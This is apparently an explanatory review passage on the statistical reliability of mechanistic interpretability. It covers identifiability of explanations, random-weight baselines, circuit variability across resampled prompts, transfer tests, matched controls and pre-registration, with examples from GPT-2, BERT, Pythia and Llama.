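*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that interpretability methods produce similar results, and proposes treating every explanation as an estimate that comes with assumptions and a margin of error. Researchers would state which questions about the model an explanation has to answer, what form it may take and how they score its mistakes. They would then calculate

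error of an explanation = average gap between its answers to those questions and the model's own

The task is identifiable if one explanation has a lower error than all the others. If several tie for the lowest error, more data on the same questions won't separate them, and researchers should report all of them. The usual faithfulness score is a special case in which the only question is what the model outputs when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit.

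To guard against dead salmons, researchers can run the same method on copies of the network with random weights, which shouldn't contain the mechanism. They then calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

If none of 20 random networks does as well as the real one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05.

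The paper tests this on probes. In BERT, probes on every layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than their randomised copies. In Pythia-160M, however, probes on the last layers located places on a map clearly better than probes on copies with random layers, although the vectors that initially represent the place names already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location.

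The paper concedes that this requirement is easy to meet. Both IOI rules would probably meet it, since a trained model could follow either and a random one would be very unlikely to. Comparison with random networks can reveal that an explanation describes a mechanism that isn't there, but it can't show which of two explanations of a real mechanism is correct. The paper asks pragmatists to make the comparison too, because a method can also look useful by chance.

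### How much circuits vary

The margin of error for circuits can be large. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured it in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. When they patched single edges in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its average. When they used edge attribution patching, a faster way to estimate the effects, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

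They then repeated whole searches. In one test, they made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. In two other tests, they generated new prompts of the same kind or reworded the old ones.

| What changed | Average overlap between circuits | Prompts on which circuit and model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the same prompts | 56% | 44% |
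| New prompts of the same kind | 79% | 30% |
| Reworded prompts | 80% | 15% |

Oddly, redrawing the old prompts changed the circuits more than writing new ones did. The averages aren't fully comparable, because the researchers didn't reword the prompts for one of their three tasks, but that wouldn't explain the figure for new prompts.

Changing the settings could have a much bigger effect. On a task that involved completing a year with a later one, two choices of settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 edges for the instruction-tuned Llama model. The circuits shared only about three edges, an overlap of 9%. Each disagreed with the model on about 20% of prompts, so neither was clearly better. On IOI, two circuits of six and nine edges overlapped by only 7%, but both disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so the low overlap is evidence of bad circuits more than of rival explanations.

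Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-identifiability. More data or a better method will help if circuits vary because researchers used too few prompts or a rough approximation, but not if several circuits fit equally well. The study can't show how much of the variation comes from each cause. They also found that circuits were less stable in the Llama models than in the much smaller GPT-2 small.

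The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 80% across at least 100 resampled datasets. The copying circuits from the largest Pythia model would probably fail, since their overlap was only 39% even though they worked well on each other's prompts. A search could also pass this test and still be wrong. If it always removed B before considering A, it would return A every time, with an overlap of 100%, and miss half the mechanism.

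### Which remedy solves which problem

Repeating a search on fresh prompts shows which parts of a circuit depend on chance. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task, depending on the model, 57–82% of the edges common to all five conditions appeared in all three searches, but almost none of the edges specific to one condition did. Keeping only the edges that most searches had selected raised accuracy by about five percentage points. But this method can fail when parts are redundant. If a model had three interchangeable parts and each search kept one at random, there might be no part that most searches kept, and the method would discard all three.

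Transfer tests help show whether a model uses one mechanism or several. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as sentences with different syntax, across four tasks and three models. Circuits found on one variant often failed on the other. For some pairs, including IOI pairs in all three models, neither circuit worked on the other variant's prompts, which is good evidence that the model handles the variants differently.

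Transfer between rare and common words was much better, perhaps because changing a sentence's structure alters the task more than changing its vocabulary does. When a circuit transfers in only one direction, the result is ambiguous, since one mechanism may include the other or the two may only partly overlap. Transfer tests also can't distinguish the two IOI rules unless they include a sentence for which the rules give different answers.

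Content-matched controls address a different mistake, thinking that a component carries information it doesn't. Yavuz caught this mistake by replacing neurons' activity with their activity on other questions about capitals. Zhang and colleagues needed another kind of matched control after adding heads to the IOI circuit to reproduce GPT-2 small's errors. The heads might simply have made the circuit favour the repeated name, so the researchers took the original circuit and raised that name's score by a fixed amount, chosen so that the circuit matched the model's right answers as often as the extended circuit did. This reproduced only 20% of the errors, compared with 75% for the added heads.

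Pre-registration means recording the methods and tests before seeing the results. Psychologists adopted it after many published findings failed to replicate, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends it for interpretability too. It stops researchers from trying many settings and reporting whichever circuit looks best. Mahale found thousands of defensible combinations of settings, so this would otherwise be easy. Zhang and colleagues recommend a modest version, in which researchers decide which circuit sizes to evaluate before the final test. But two teams could register different settings in good faith and still contradict each other. Pre-registration is also a poor fit for exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses.

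### What counts as a circuit

Researchers can't say how many circuits a task has until they agree on what a circuit is. For the XOR networks, Méloux and colleagues used a formal definition that counts any part of a network connecting an input to an output as a circuit, even if it doesn't do the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues, however, require a circuit to recover much of the model's performance.

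Even circuits for IOI can be different kinds of object. When Zhang and colleagues run the original circuit, they keep 26 heads at particular positions in the sentence and leave every MLP active. ACDC's circuit for the same task is a list of 402 connections. It is hard to say which is smaller, and harder to say whether they are the same circuit.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) shows that the answer depends partly on whether circuits are built from whole components or single neurons. In five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, circuits made of whole components were similar from one prompt to the next, but also similar for unrelated tasks, because they contained largely the same MLPs. Circuits made of single neurons differed between tasks, but also varied between prompts for the same task. The paper argues that a good circuit should be both consistent across a task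 and specific to it. It concludes that whole components are too coarse to isolate the mechanism for a task, and single neurons are too fine to describe the task in general.

Two searches of one model can return very different circuits, so finding different circuits in a large model and a smaller related model is weak evidence that the larger one has a new mechanism. Researchers would also need to show that the two circuits respond differently to equivalent interventions.
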